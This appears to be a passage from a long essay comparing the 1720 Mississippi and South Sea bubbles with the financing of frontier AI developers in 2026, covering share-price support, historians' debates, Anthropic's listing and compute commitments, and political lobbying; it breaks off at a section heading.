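Law also had to maintain that expectation. Buyers paid for the new shares in instalments, and, as in London, anyone who missed one lost the share and the money already paid. If the price fell too far, buyers would stop paying and the debt conversion would fail. Velde, in the shorter study, calls this the bubble trap. Law used the prospect of a rising price to persuade creditors to accept a low income, so he had to push the price up and then hold it there.

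The company began to support the price well before the crash. In early October 1719 it offered to buy any share for 5,000 livres, the price of its new shares, and that autumn it lent 2,500 livres against each share. In one week in November it sold shares worth 30 million livres to hold the price down. In late December it opened an office that traded its shares at a price it set each day, and by mid-February it had spent 800 million livres there. Velde concludes that from January at the latest, the quoted price reflected Law's policy rather than an open market.

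An issuer can behave this way without being dishonest. Law put much of his fortune into French land, which suggests he was not planning to run away with the money. He defended his use of force in economic policy by remarking that "some sick men refuse to heal". He also believed that shares yielding 2 per cent were correctly priced, which made the danger worse because he had no reason to stop supporting the price.

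The evidence about motives in London is weaker. Most historians think South Sea officials created the boom to enrich themselves, but *Riding a wave* (Kleer, 2014) examined records of the officials' own securities trading and found little support for that view. This is a good reason not to treat every loan or subscription as part of a plot. But even directors who wanted nothing for themselves needed subscribers to keep paying their instalments, and a falling share price would have discouraged subscribers from paying.

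A company is under the most pressure to manage its share price when it still needs investors for its next step and those investors decide by looking at the price. It then has a reason, unrelated to its business, to spend money on its shares. The backers of William Phips's treasure voyage in the 1680s were not in this position. They paid for a ship and waited for silver, and the price of their shares could not affect how much silver was on the seabed.

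### Where each scheme broke

Law ruined his currency by supporting the shares. From March 1720, shareholders could exchange their shares for notes at a fixed price of 9,000 livres each. By the end of May, 2,235 million livres of notes were in issue, nearly twice the value of all the coin in France. Goetzmann dates the bursting of the Mississippi Bubble to this fixed exchange rate.

Law tried to compel people to hold the notes. From 27 February 1720 nobody could legally own more than 500 livres in coin or make a payment above 100 livres except in notes. On 11 March he announced that private people could not hold gold from May. He could not compel foreign merchants to hold the notes, and their value on the exchanges had started to fall in January. Prices in Paris rose 25 per cent that month.

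Law had ordered a gradual reduction in the number of livres that each silver coin was worth, and expected this to lower all other prices. He argued that shares and notes should fall by a similar amount, and the decree of 21 May followed from this reasoning. But in March he had promised that the value of a banknote would never change. People who had never bought a share now stood to lose half their money.

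The regent dismissed Law on 28 May, then brought him back within days. Law spent the next months trying to draw in the surplus notes by exchanging them for bonds, bank accounts and more shares. In June the government put 1,000 million livres of ordinary annuities on sale, which began to undo the conversion. After Law fled, officials examined the remaining claims and turned them into new government debt. They reduced the claims by about a quarter overall but left those of 500 livres or less untouched. Velde estimates that by March 1722 the average noteholder could recover about 20 per cent of face value. By 1724 interest on the public debt cost the crown about 87 million livres a year, compared with 94 million in 1717.

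The South Sea Company could not print legal money, so its scheme failed when buyers ran short of cash. Neal and Schubert infer from exchange rates that foreign speculators were already moving money from London to Amsterdam in June and to Hamburg in July. The directors worried that smaller companies were also drawing money away from their shares, and on 18 August they used a court writ to try to close some of those companies. Neal and Schubert argue that the writ accidentally set off the panic. On 24 August the company opened its last subscription and asked for a fifth of the price at once, up from a tenth in June.

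The Sword Blade bank stopped redeeming its notes on 24 September, which made cash even scarcer. By 1 October, a June subscriber who had made only the first payment still owed £900 for stock worth less than a third of that. Many of the shares pledged to the company as security were now worth less than the loans made against them.

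## Historians' explanations of the price rise

The terms of the South Sea offers explain why the directors wanted a high share price, but not why buyers were willing to pay it. Historians have attributed the buyers' behaviour to folly, calculated speculation, hopes for new kinds of business and the way companies issued their shares. Which explanation is right matters for policy, because a government that restrained foolish investors in 1720 might also have cut off money for a promising industry.

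### Mackay's tale of folly

The Scottish journalist Charles Mackay popularised the view that folly drove up prices in his 1841 book about the delusions of crowds. In his chapter on Britain, *The South-Sea Bubble* (Econlib), he writes that everybody had heard of the gold and silver mines of Peru and Mexico and believed they would never run out. His most famous anecdote is about a promoter who advertised a company for a highly profitable undertaking but would tell nobody what it was. He asked for a deposit of £2 on each £100 share, collected £2,000 in a few hours and left the country the same evening.

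Julian Hoppit, in *The Myths of the South Sea Bubble* (2002), argues that writers exaggerated the ruin caused by the crash and repeated invented anecdotes, including the story of a stranger who collected £2,000 in deposits in one morning and disappeared. Newspaper advertisements from 1720 support him. According to an article in *Financial History* (2020), which calls the story a fable, investors in a new scheme first paid a tiny sum, often a shilling, for a permit to become shareholders later. Promoters typically waited several weeks before asking for amounts like £2 a share, and few schemes got that far. By then the shareholders were holding meetings and electing managers, and known bankers were looking after the money. A stranger could hardly have collected so much in one morning and disappeared with it.

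Contemporaries also wrote of widespread ruin. In September 1720 the antiquary William Stukeley described "thousands of families ruined", according to Newton and the Mint. Such language was partly moral. *Devil and South Sea Bubble* (2025) describes a belief that the Devil had tempted people into greed to ruin the nation. People who had lost money also had reason to overstate their losses, because they wanted Parliament to punish the directors.

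Some investors lost heavily, but many profited. In *Isaac Newton and the perils of the financial South Sea* (2020), Odlyzko estimates that people who bought South Sea stock by mid-1719 and kept it for a few years gained about 50 per cent, plus generous dividends. Isaac Newton, then Master of the Royal Mint, lost about £10,000 of a fortune of just over £30,000, but his estate was again worth about £30,000 when he died in 1727. The story that he could not bear to hear the words "South Sea" first appeared about two generations after his death.

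Hoppit's corrections remove much of the colourful evidence for mass folly, but they do not prove that investors were sensible. Historians had to turn to prices to judge whether they were.

### Were the subscription receipts mispriced?

*Financial markets can go mad* (Dale, Johnson and Tang, 2005) tests whether investors in 1720 were rational by comparing the price of South Sea stock with the price of subscription receipts, which showed how much a subscriber had paid towards new stock. The two gave their owners nearly the same thing, so a receipt should have been worth roughly the price of the stock minus the instalments still due.

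The two prices drifted further apart as the boom went on. Dale and his co-authors found no rational explanation for the gap and attributed it to biased decisions by investors. In the University of Southampton's *Do investors behave like lemmings?* (2005), Dale said that governments must be ready in extreme situations to intervene against unbridled speculation in shares or property.

Shea rejects the test because the subscription contracts included a default option, which limited a buyer's loss to what he had already paid.

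Suppose a subscriber still owes £700 on a share that has an equal chance of being worth £1,000 or £200 when the money falls due. If he must pay, he will either gain £300 or lose £500, so the receipt is worth minus £100 on average. If he can choose not to pay, he will gain either £300 or nothing, so the receipt is worth £150. A historian who thought that the subscriber had to pay would conclude that buyers who paid £150 for the receipt were overpaying by £250.

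The gap also grows when the price becomes harder to predict. If the share could be worth either £1,100 or £100, its average value is still £600. The receipt is still worth minus £100 to someone who must pay, but its value to someone who can walk away rises to £200. We would therefore expect the gap to widen as the market becomes more volatile, even if buyers are sensible.

Frehen and colleagues found independent support for Shea in the account books of the Rotterdam insurance company, which let subscribers return their shares instead of paying what they owed. This evidence is Dutch, but Shea's reading of British law and company records supports the same conclusion. Shea called the work of Dale and his co-authors "irretrievably flawed", and Dale replied the same year in *Pitfalls in the quest for South Sea rationality*.

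Shea has the better case about the receipts, but showing that they were reasonably priced relative to the stock does not show that the stock was worth £950. If the contracts were at fault rather than investors' judgment, a government would have had more reason to regulate the contracts, for example by requiring a larger first payment than the tenth that June subscribers paid.

The records of people who borrowed to buy shares give better evidence of poor judgement. In *Credit Provision and Stock Trading*, Braggion, Frehen and Jerphanion collected every transaction in the shares of three major British companies. Borrowers tended to buy after the price had risen and sell after it had fallen. They also subscribed to overvalued shares and lost heavily. This was partly because people inclined to trade badly chose to borrow, and partly because borrowing changed how people traded. Limits on lending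 against shares would address both causes, even if most other investors were behaving sensibly.

### Speculators who knew the price was too high

An investor who thinks a share is overpriced may still buy it if he expects to sell it to someone else for more. In *Riding the South Sea Bubble*, Temin and Voth (2004) studied the daily trades of Hoare's Bank, a young London bank. They argue that the bank knew a bubble was under way and bought South Sea stock anyway. The wiki page *South Sea Bubble (1720)* reports their figure for the bank's profit as about £28,000.

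Economists often expect informed traders to end a bubble by selling. In theory, limits on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply) or other constraints might stop them. Temin and Voth found that no such limit constrained Hoare's bank, which kept buying because it could predict that other investors would remain enthusiastic. A trader who sold alone would have missed the rest of the rise without bringing the price down, so it made sense to wait for an event that would make many people sell together.

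Others in London reasoned similarly. Odlyzko quotes a June 1720 letter in which a banker who had long doubted the scheme wrote that "when the rest of the world is mad we must imitate them". Even the Bank of England, which had competed with the South Sea Company for the right to convert the national debt, later asked the company to accept the Bank's own government securities in exchange for stock.

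Hoare's is only one firm, and it succeeded. Newton's trades show how hard its strategy was. He sold his South Sea stock in April 1720 at a profit of about £20,000, then put nearly all his money back into it in June, near the peak. Odlyzko attributes his return to groupthink, but no document records his reasons, and his purchases would look much the same if he had planned, like Hoare's, to sell before the crash.

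Thomas Guy started selling on 22 April and did not buy back in. According to an article in *Financial History* (2018), he owned about five times as much stock as Newton and finished selling it at almost the same time as Newton started buying again. He used his profits to found Guy's Hospital in London.

Newton and Guy sold during a public argument about the value of the stock. On 9 April an anonymous article in the *Flying Post* claimed that South Sea shareholders would be better off the more the company charged for new stock. This was true for existing shareholders, but they would gain at the expense of new ones. At least three printed refutations followed, the first on 16 April and the second, by Archibald Hutcheson, on 21 April. The share price hardly moved until late May, when it began to climb steeply.

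If Temin and Voth are right, simply publishing the facts would not have ended the boom, because some buyers already knew them. An official announcement might have done more, since each trader would have known that all the others had heard it. The writ that the directors obtained against rival companies in August may have had this effect by accident. A government that made such an announcement to end a boom could choose when the selling started but could not control how far prices fell.

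### New industries

Frehen and colleagues asked which companies' share prices rose most. If the cause was irrational enthusiasm for shares in general, prices should have risen by similar amounts for all kinds of company. If it was excitement about converting government debt into shares, the prices of other financial companies should also have risen sharply.

The researchers collected prices for 26 Dutch shares from the *Leydse Courant* and combined them with London price lists. Shares in the four large Atlantic trading companies (Mississippi, South Sea, Royal African and Dutch West India) rose between sevenfold and tenfold. Shares in the two East India companies, which traded with Asia, rose much less, and the Dutch one gained only 39 per cent from its lowest price to its highest. The difference appeared in both London and the Netherlands, so it was probably not an accident of one market.

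For smaller London companies, Frehen and colleagues relied on *The Bubbler's Mirror*, a satirical print from 1721. They compared each share's highest price with its face value or, for some companies, its lowest market price.

| Business | Companies | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 8 | 2,013% |
| Property | 2 | 1,625% |
| Commodities | 12 | 1,208% |
| Manufacturing | 6 | 1,166% |
| Atlantic trade | 4 | 895% |
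| Shipping and fishing | 6 | 875% |
| Services | 3 | 567% |
| Asian trade | 1 | 349% |
| Banking and finance | 3 | 335% |

These figures support the insurance explanation better than the Atlantic one. Shares in the Atlantic companies rose less than the average for all 45 companies, which was 1,172 per cent. Their rise looks large only when compared with that of the East India Company, which is a single firm.

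The insurance figures also depend heavily on a few extreme cases. General Insurance shares rose from two shillings and sixpence to £8, while Sun Fire Office shares only doubled. A standard test on the percentage gains suggests that chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference between insurers and other companies. When Frehen and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce the weight of the extreme cases, they found that chance would produce such a difference 22 per cent of the time.

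One explanation links high prices to innovation, drawing on a theory by the economists Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi. When nobody knows how profitable a new kind of business will be, a small chance of enormous success can justify a high price. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of being worth £1,500 a share and a 90 per cent chance of being worth £50. Its expected value is £195 a share. If news then rules out the enormous success, the price should fall by about three-quarters, to £50, even though £195 was reasonable before the news.

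In 1720 investors had reasons to expect change in both Atlantic trade and marine insurance. A war that ended in February had challenged Spain's control of trade with the Americas. British merchants had previously bought marine insurance from individuals or small groups who pooled their money. The new chartered companies, the London Assurance and the Royal Exchange Assurance, could raise far more capital by selling shares, and both lasted into the twentieth century. The Atlantic trade grew into one of the main systems of world commerce, and much of its profit came from the enslavement of Africans, so even a share price that later earnings justified could reflect an industry that did terrible harm.

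Between the start and end of 1720, share prices rose by 45 per cent for the South Sea Company, 91 per cent for the Royal African Company and 51 per cent for the Dutch West India Company. Frehen and colleagues suggest that speculators may therefore have anticipated a lasting gain in value. Much of the rise still disappeared, and the end of 1720 is too early to show whether the remaining gain lasted.

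They also argue that debt conversion did not drive the boom, because bank shares rose least and no Dutch company was set up to take over government debt. But the South Sea Company could have started speculation that spread to other shares, so insurers' gains do not rule out an important role for the conversion.

In *Recreating the South Sea Bubble*, Giusti, Noussair and Voth had people trade an asset in a laboratory under rules copied from 1720. They found that exchanging debt for shares did most to raise the price, which supports the conversion explanation. Payment by instalments added to the effect, but the right to default mattered little. An experiment cannot reproduce the politics or excitement of 1720, but it lets researchers change one rule at a time, which they cannot do with the historical record.

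According to Frehen and colleagues, Peter Garber argued in 1990 that plausible returns on the South Sea Company's capital might have justified its share price. Odlyzko's account of the directors' plans makes this hard to accept. The directors never published a full business plan, and the one they had to show Parliament after the crash relied mainly on money from selling shares to pay the promised dividends. Investors could have had good reasons to be hopeful about Atlantic trade, but the company had no convincing way to earn enough to justify its share price.

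If innovation was the main cause, a government would have been right to let investors take the risk. Frehen and colleagues think that more public investment in marine insurance might have followed without the crash. This argument is strongest for the insurers and weakest for the South Sea Company, whose main business was handling government interest payments.

### How the London Assurance issued its shares

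Acheson, Aldous and Quinn (2023), in *The anatomy of a bubble company*, studied the London Assurance using its own shareholder records. They question how novel insurance was, since joint-stock companies and insurance were both common by 1720. They accept that investors at the time saw the combination as new, but they think the way the company issued its shares explains much of the price movement.

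In December 1719 the company's promoters sold 463 people the right to buy shares. Each received a receipt, or scrip, that they could resell. Every receipt covered at least ten shares, and after 18 January nobody could split one. The price stayed between £3 and £6 a share until late April and reached £135 on 15 August. By then the smallest possible purchase cost £1,350, or about £285,000 in modern money.

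Someone with a single receipt had to sell all of it or none. Many investors probably wanted to sell part of their holding as the price rose, and their sales might have slowed the rise. Buying scrip was also a better gamble than buying shares, because the owner could decline to make later payments, although almost nobody did.

Some of the increase followed real news. The price rose from about £14 to £55 in May and early June, while Parliament was approving the company's charter. But it then more than doubled without any important new information about the business.

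On 11 August the directors began replacing the scrip with shares. They also proposed to issue 40,000 new shares, which would have reduced each existing owner's stake. Owners had to hand in their scrip, could not sell while they waited for the shares, and had to commit to future payments. Newspapers announced the change on 13 August. On 16 August the price fell by 7.4 per cent.

The price fell by 17.4 per cent on 22 August and by 31.8 per cent on 3 September. Acheson and colleagues accept that bad news may explain the fall on 22 August. A writ had threatened companies that exceeded their charters, and the company had reportedly insured ships lost on the way from Jamaica. They found no such news on 3 September, but the deadline for handing in receipts had just passed, and owners did not know whether the company would still accept theirs. It later accepted 23 late receipts, 11 of them from its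 own directors, who may have used the confusion to buy scrip cheaply. The price rose by 11.2 per cent on 5 September, when trading in the new shares began and people could buy fewer than ten at a time.

The change from scrip to shares weakens one argument for the innovation explanation. Frehen and colleagues showed that the two insurers' prices peaked on the same day and moved closely with the rest of the market, as if news about insurance had driven them. But the Royal Exchange Assurance also asked its shareholders to register on 13 August, so the change could account for the shared peak.

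The evidence for this explanation is detailed for only one company, and a shortage of sellers can push a price up only if buyers already want the shares. Acheson and colleagues allow that excitement about corporate insurance, or speculation on further price rises, may have created that demand.

The boom also changed who owned the company. The promoters had chosen their first subscribers carefully, favouring merchants and people with political connections and trying to keep speculators out. A year after the subscription, only 19 per cent of those subscribers still owned shares, compared with 86 per cent at the Bank of England, which was founded in 1694 without a bubble in its shares. People who bought near the peak replaced the insurance experts, and were later replaced by passive investors who wanted dividends. Acheson and colleagues think this may partly explain why the company competed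 poorly with private insurers. The combined marine insurance market share of the company and the Royal Exchange Assurance fell from an estimated 10 per cent to 3 per cent by 1810.

Rules for how companies issue shares would fit this explanation. A company could have let owners sell small amounts, announced firm dates for each stage and barred directors from trading while those dates were uncertain. None of these rules would require officials to decide whether the price was too high.

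### Telling a bubble from a sound bet

Investors in the summer of 1720 could be right that an industry would grow and still lose most of their money, because they also had to judge whether a particular company would profit from the growth and whether its shares were worth their current price. Atlantic trade did grow, but the South Sea Company earned little from it. Corporate insurance survived, but London Assurance shares lost 81 per cent of their value between 5 September and the end of November.

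Contemporaries could judge the South Sea Company more easily than the insurers. Most of its income was interest from the government, and Hutcheson and other critics could show that no plausible trading profit would justify the price. The insurers had barely started business, so investors had no earnings to check. Both supporters and opponents expected the insurers to dominate marine insurance quickly, and only later experience proved this wrong. For such a new business, a high price during a boom is weak evidence that investors were foolish, and a later crash does not prove that the original investment was unreasonable.

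Insiders' sales were not a clear warning either. Most of the London Assurance's first subscribers sold out, but all 27 directors who held shares in August 1720 kept some for at least a year, and about three-quarters kept some for five years.

Correctly judging that the shares were overvalued did little to help investors predict when the price would fall. Newton and Guy had good reason to sell in April, but the price nearly tripled from the end of that month to the end of June. A regulator who called the shares overvalued in April would have looked wrong for months, but waiting for proof would have meant acting after the crash.

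Officials could have required larger first payments and limited lending against shares without knowing whether there was a bubble. These rules would have reduced losses if the shares were overpriced, but they would also have kept out some investors with little cash. The London Assurance was already closed to anyone who could not afford ten shares at once.

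## How frontier AI is financed in 2026

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have to order enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, years before they know how much customers will buy. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that a developer that orders too little may lose customers to rivals, while one that orders too much may not earn enough to pay for it. Developers cover the gap between compute costs and revenue with money from private investors, the stock market, lenders and compute suppliers.

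### Private rounds and stock market listings

A private company raises money in rounds, selling new shares to a small group of funds and other companies at a price that implies a valuation for the whole company. Anthropic (2026) announced a round of $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, so the buyers received just under 7 per cent of the company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reached a valuation of $852 billion in March after raising $122 billion, according to anintent.pages.dev, which cites TechCrunch.

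SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public on 12 June, five months before Anthropic did (CBS News, *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). SpaceX was valued at $1.75 trillion at listing (Tangermann, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, 2026).

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but sold 980 million at $83. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million, bringing the total to about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion, and the rest went to selling shareholders. Seven technology companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought a further $26.0 billion of shares at the same price. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares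 carry no votes, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters.

OpenAI is still private but preparing for a possible listing in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). At the end of November its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that this was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's target for the quarter.

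### What Anthropic earns

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts in its prospectus, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier, but quarterly growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third.

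Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company blamed compute bought at short notice, which costs far more than compute under long contracts, and a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Excluding donations and pay in shares, its operating profit was 15% of revenue.

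Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of the loss to an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and the company must record the increase as a loss even though it pays no cash. The operating loss for the nine months was about $1.3 billion.

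Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion of it. Customers have therefore paid for most of its compute.

### Commitments to 2045

Anthropic has also promised to pay for compute it will use over the next two decades. It left the total blank in the first version of its prospectus on 26 October, which is probably why early estimates differed so much. Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion, while *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a much lower figure. Anthropic filled in the total as $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November.

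| Period | Amount Anthropic has committed |
|---|---|
| 12 months from 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Rest of the period to the end of 2030 | $380.9 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion |

This total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

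The payments due in the first year are slightly more than the roughly $68 billion Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sales in November added about $118 billion before fees. Together these would cover all but $187 billion of the $452 billion due by the end of 2030. Customers or new investors would have to provide the rest, about $44 billion a year, on top of wages and every other cost. Anthropic could probably manage this even if its revenue stayed at its current level. Its ability to pay the $449 billion due after 2030 is much less certain, because nobody knows what compute will cost by then or how many people will want to buy it.

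Anthropic owes at least $276 billion of the total to three cloud companies, which rent out computers in their data centres. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as the companies deliver it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. Amodei responds that the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of what it thinks possible.

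Some commitments are easier to leave. Anthropic rents compute from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, a contract worth up to $45 billion, but the investment blog inter.capital notes that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. SpaceX can therefore count on only about $3.75 billion at any time. The South Sea Company faced a similar risk with its June subscribers, who could abandon their subscriptions after the first payment.

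### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers. In April 2026, according to inter.capital, it agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in the company, with $5 billion paid immediately and the rest if Anthropic met certain milestones. Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites Amazon's quarterly report for a line of credit to Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers the compute.

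When a supplier invests in its own customer, demand can look stronger than it is. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker has spent a net $4 billion in cash, but it reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit, and owns shares that it bought for $10 billion. If its own investors value it at 25 times its profit and assume that the sale will recur every year, its market value rises by $150 billion. If the developer later fails, the chip maker loses both the value of its shares and the future sales.

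The $26.0 billion that the seven companies invested in Anthropic in November equals more than a third of its compute bill for the next year, but less than 3 per cent of its total commitments. The suppliers cannot keep up their sales for long by financing Anthropic, so most of the money will eventually have to come from its customers.

Cloud companies have to build data centres before they can rent them out, and even the richest are raising outside money. In June Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

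Lenders pay for some of the equipment directly. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June. To keep the debt off Anthropic's accounts, a company set up for the purpose would borrow the money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The lenders would depend on Anthropic's rent and on the resale value of the chips. Broadcom, which helps to design and supply the chips, would guarantee part of that value on the safer portion of the debt. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Broadcom could have to pay on the guarantee while also losing orders and the value of the Anthropic shares it bought in November.

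### Share prices after the listings

Share prices were already falling when Anthropic listed. By 20 November all three main US indexes had fallen at least 10 per cent from their recent peaks, a drop investors call a correction. That day the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 1,261 points (Venema, 2026, *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink*).

Anthropic's share price swung much more widely than the market. The first-day prices below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), and the late November prices come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The December prices come from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), and the closing price for 3 December is calculated from the percentage change it reports.

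| Date | Anthropic share price |
|---|---|
| Listing price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| Lowest price, following week | $73.85 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 |
| 3 December, close | about $121 |
| 4 December, high | $124.17 |
| 4 December, 9.47 a.m. in New York | $114.44 |

The price fell by a third from the first trade to its low within about a week. By 3 December it was more than 60 per cent above that low.

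A small supply of shares may have exaggerated these movements. The market value reported in Bhuiyan (2026), *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, implies about 13.4 billion shares, so the public offering covered only about 8 per cent of the company. Insiders in American listings usually agree not to sell for several months. The London Assurance had a similar shortage of sellers in 1720, when owners could not split their receipts.

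On 4 December the Nasdaq Composite fell another 2.4 per cent. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell 7.8 per cent after a report that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly accounts. News of OpenAI's disappointing revenue came out at about the same time. Associated Press' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reports that most shares outside technology rose, and that investors doubted whether AI could earn enough to justify the spending on chips and data centres.

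### The case for a bubble and the evidence of demand

Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission until 2025, and the investor Ruchir Sharma, in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, have argued that AI investment is a bubble. OpenAI's stalled revenue and Anthropic's slower growth give this view some support. Competition is also pushing prices down, and Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

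The share price also depends on much more growth. At $114 a share, Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion. If investors eventually pay 20 times its yearly profit, it needs to earn $75 billion a year to justify that value. At its recent margin of 15 per cent, that would take $500 billion in yearly revenue, more than seven times its current pace. If the margin doubled, it would take $250 billion, less than four times the current pace. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, so neither figure is absurd, but the company would have to keep growing quickly while its rivals cut their prices.

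The research newsletter Exponential View, however, estimates that revenue from AI infrastructure is 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. A large stock of idle computers would make that ratio much lower, so the data centres already running seem to have paying tenants.

The ratio leaves out data centres that are still under construction. If these would double the yearly cost and had no tenants yet, the ratio would fall to about 72 per cent. The ratio also does not distinguish between rent that developers pay out of sales and rent they pay with investors' money. This matters little for Anthropic, whose sales have covered nearly all its operating costs this year, but it could matter much more for a developer with heavy losses.

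Spending by Anthropic's customers is also evidence of demand. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous year, and that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. The company's expensive purchases of short-term compute suggest that customers wanted more than it could supply.

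This evidence makes it hard to argue that the industry has no real business, but it does not show that the shares are worth their price. The insurers of 1720 also had a real business, but people who bought their shares at the peak lost most of their money.

### Comparison with 1720

| Feature | London and Paris, 1720 | Frontier AI, 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of income | Mainly payments from the state | Sales to customers | No |
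| Leverage | Share buyers owed instalments and loans | Developers owe long contracts, and data centre builders borrow | Partly |
| Need for a rising share price | Essential to the debt exchange | Useful for raising more money | Partly |
| State's fiscal stake | The state's own debt was in the scheme | Indirect, through taxes | No |
| Small investors | Annuity holders took shares | Savers hold shares through funds | Partly |

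In 1720 critics could calculate that the South Sea Company's interest from the government would never justify its share price. Investors today have a harder time valuing Anthropic because its revenue comes from customers and is growing fast. Their position is closer to that of the people who bought shares in the new insurers, except that Anthropic already has billions of dollars of sales to examine.

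**Leverage.** In 1720 most of the borrowing was by people buying shares, so a fall in price made them stop paying or sell. Buyers in Anthropic's listing paid the full $83 at once. The dangerous debts in 2026 belong to companies that have promised to pay for data centres or borrowed to build them. A fall in the share price does not trigger these debts directly, but a fall in revenue would hurt developers, cloud companies, chip makers and lenders at the same time.

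Anthropic does not need a high share price to keep operating, unlike John Law and the South Sea directors, whose schemes depended on one. Its price fell below $83 within days of the listing, and the company lost none of the money it had raised. It still benefits from a high price, because it pays staff partly in shares and can raise money by selling a smaller stake. OpenAI is in a weaker position because it has yet to sell its shares to the public, so it has good reason to want AI share prices to stay high until it does.

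By 1720 France and Britain had converted government debt into shares in the Mississippi and South Sea companies, so the crash became a problem of public finance. The US government has no comparable debt tied to any AI developer. It would lose tax revenue if AI profits and share prices fell, as it would in a downturn in any large industry.

**Small investors.** Before November most people could not buy Anthropic shares directly, though some could buy funds that held them. capefearadvisors mentions one listed fund with about 18 per cent of its assets in Anthropic. The company will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 21 December. Funds that track the index will then have to buy the shares at the market price, on behalf of savers who may never have thought about AI. Holders of short annuities in 1720 had a little more choice, since they could refuse the South Sea Company's shares.

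## How booms bend political decisions

The South Sea Company needed an Act of Parliament before it could offer shares for the national debt. Its directors got one by publicly outbidding the Bank of England and secretly crediting ministers and courtiers with stock. AI companies and their investors have also sought favourable laws since 2025, mainly through lobbying and election spending. But in the same period the US government blacklisted Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies.

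### The auction for the national debt

The House of Commons considered the South Sea Company's first proposal on 22 January 1720. According to British History Online's *First Parliament of George I*, friends of the Bank of England replied that it had served the government in its hardest years and deserved preference over a company "that had never done any thing for the Nation". On 27 January the Bank offered to pay the government about £2 million more than the company had, and to pay it sooner. Members then gave the company until 1 February to improve its terms.

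Both sides came back with new schemes. Robert Walpole, a former Chancellor of the Exchequer who would soon lead the government, spoke for the Bank. John Aislabie, then Chancellor, argued that the company's terms were better for the public. The House agreed and passed the bill on 2 April by 172 votes to 55.

The bidding contest raised the company's offer to the government from £3 million to as much as £7.5 million in ten days. But the company planned to pay with surplus stock, so if all the debt was exchanged, the higher bid raised the share price it needed from about £110 to about £124. Accepting that bid gave Parliament a reason to want the price to rise.

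The state had a legitimate interest in cheaper debt, but that does not explain why ministers tolerated a stock price of £950. The Commons' Committee of Secrecy, which investigated the scheme in 1721, calculated that the directors could have paid the government in full without selling any stock above £150. Existing shareholders would still have made nearly £1.5 million.

George I had interests of his own, and was the company's honorary governor. In May 1720 he told the Commons that merchants had offered him a considerable sum for the charters of two marine insurance companies, and that he would use the money to pay the debts of his civil government. One member proposed asking how large those debts were, but the House voted against this and thanked the king for not imposing a new tax.

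### Stock for ministers and courtiers

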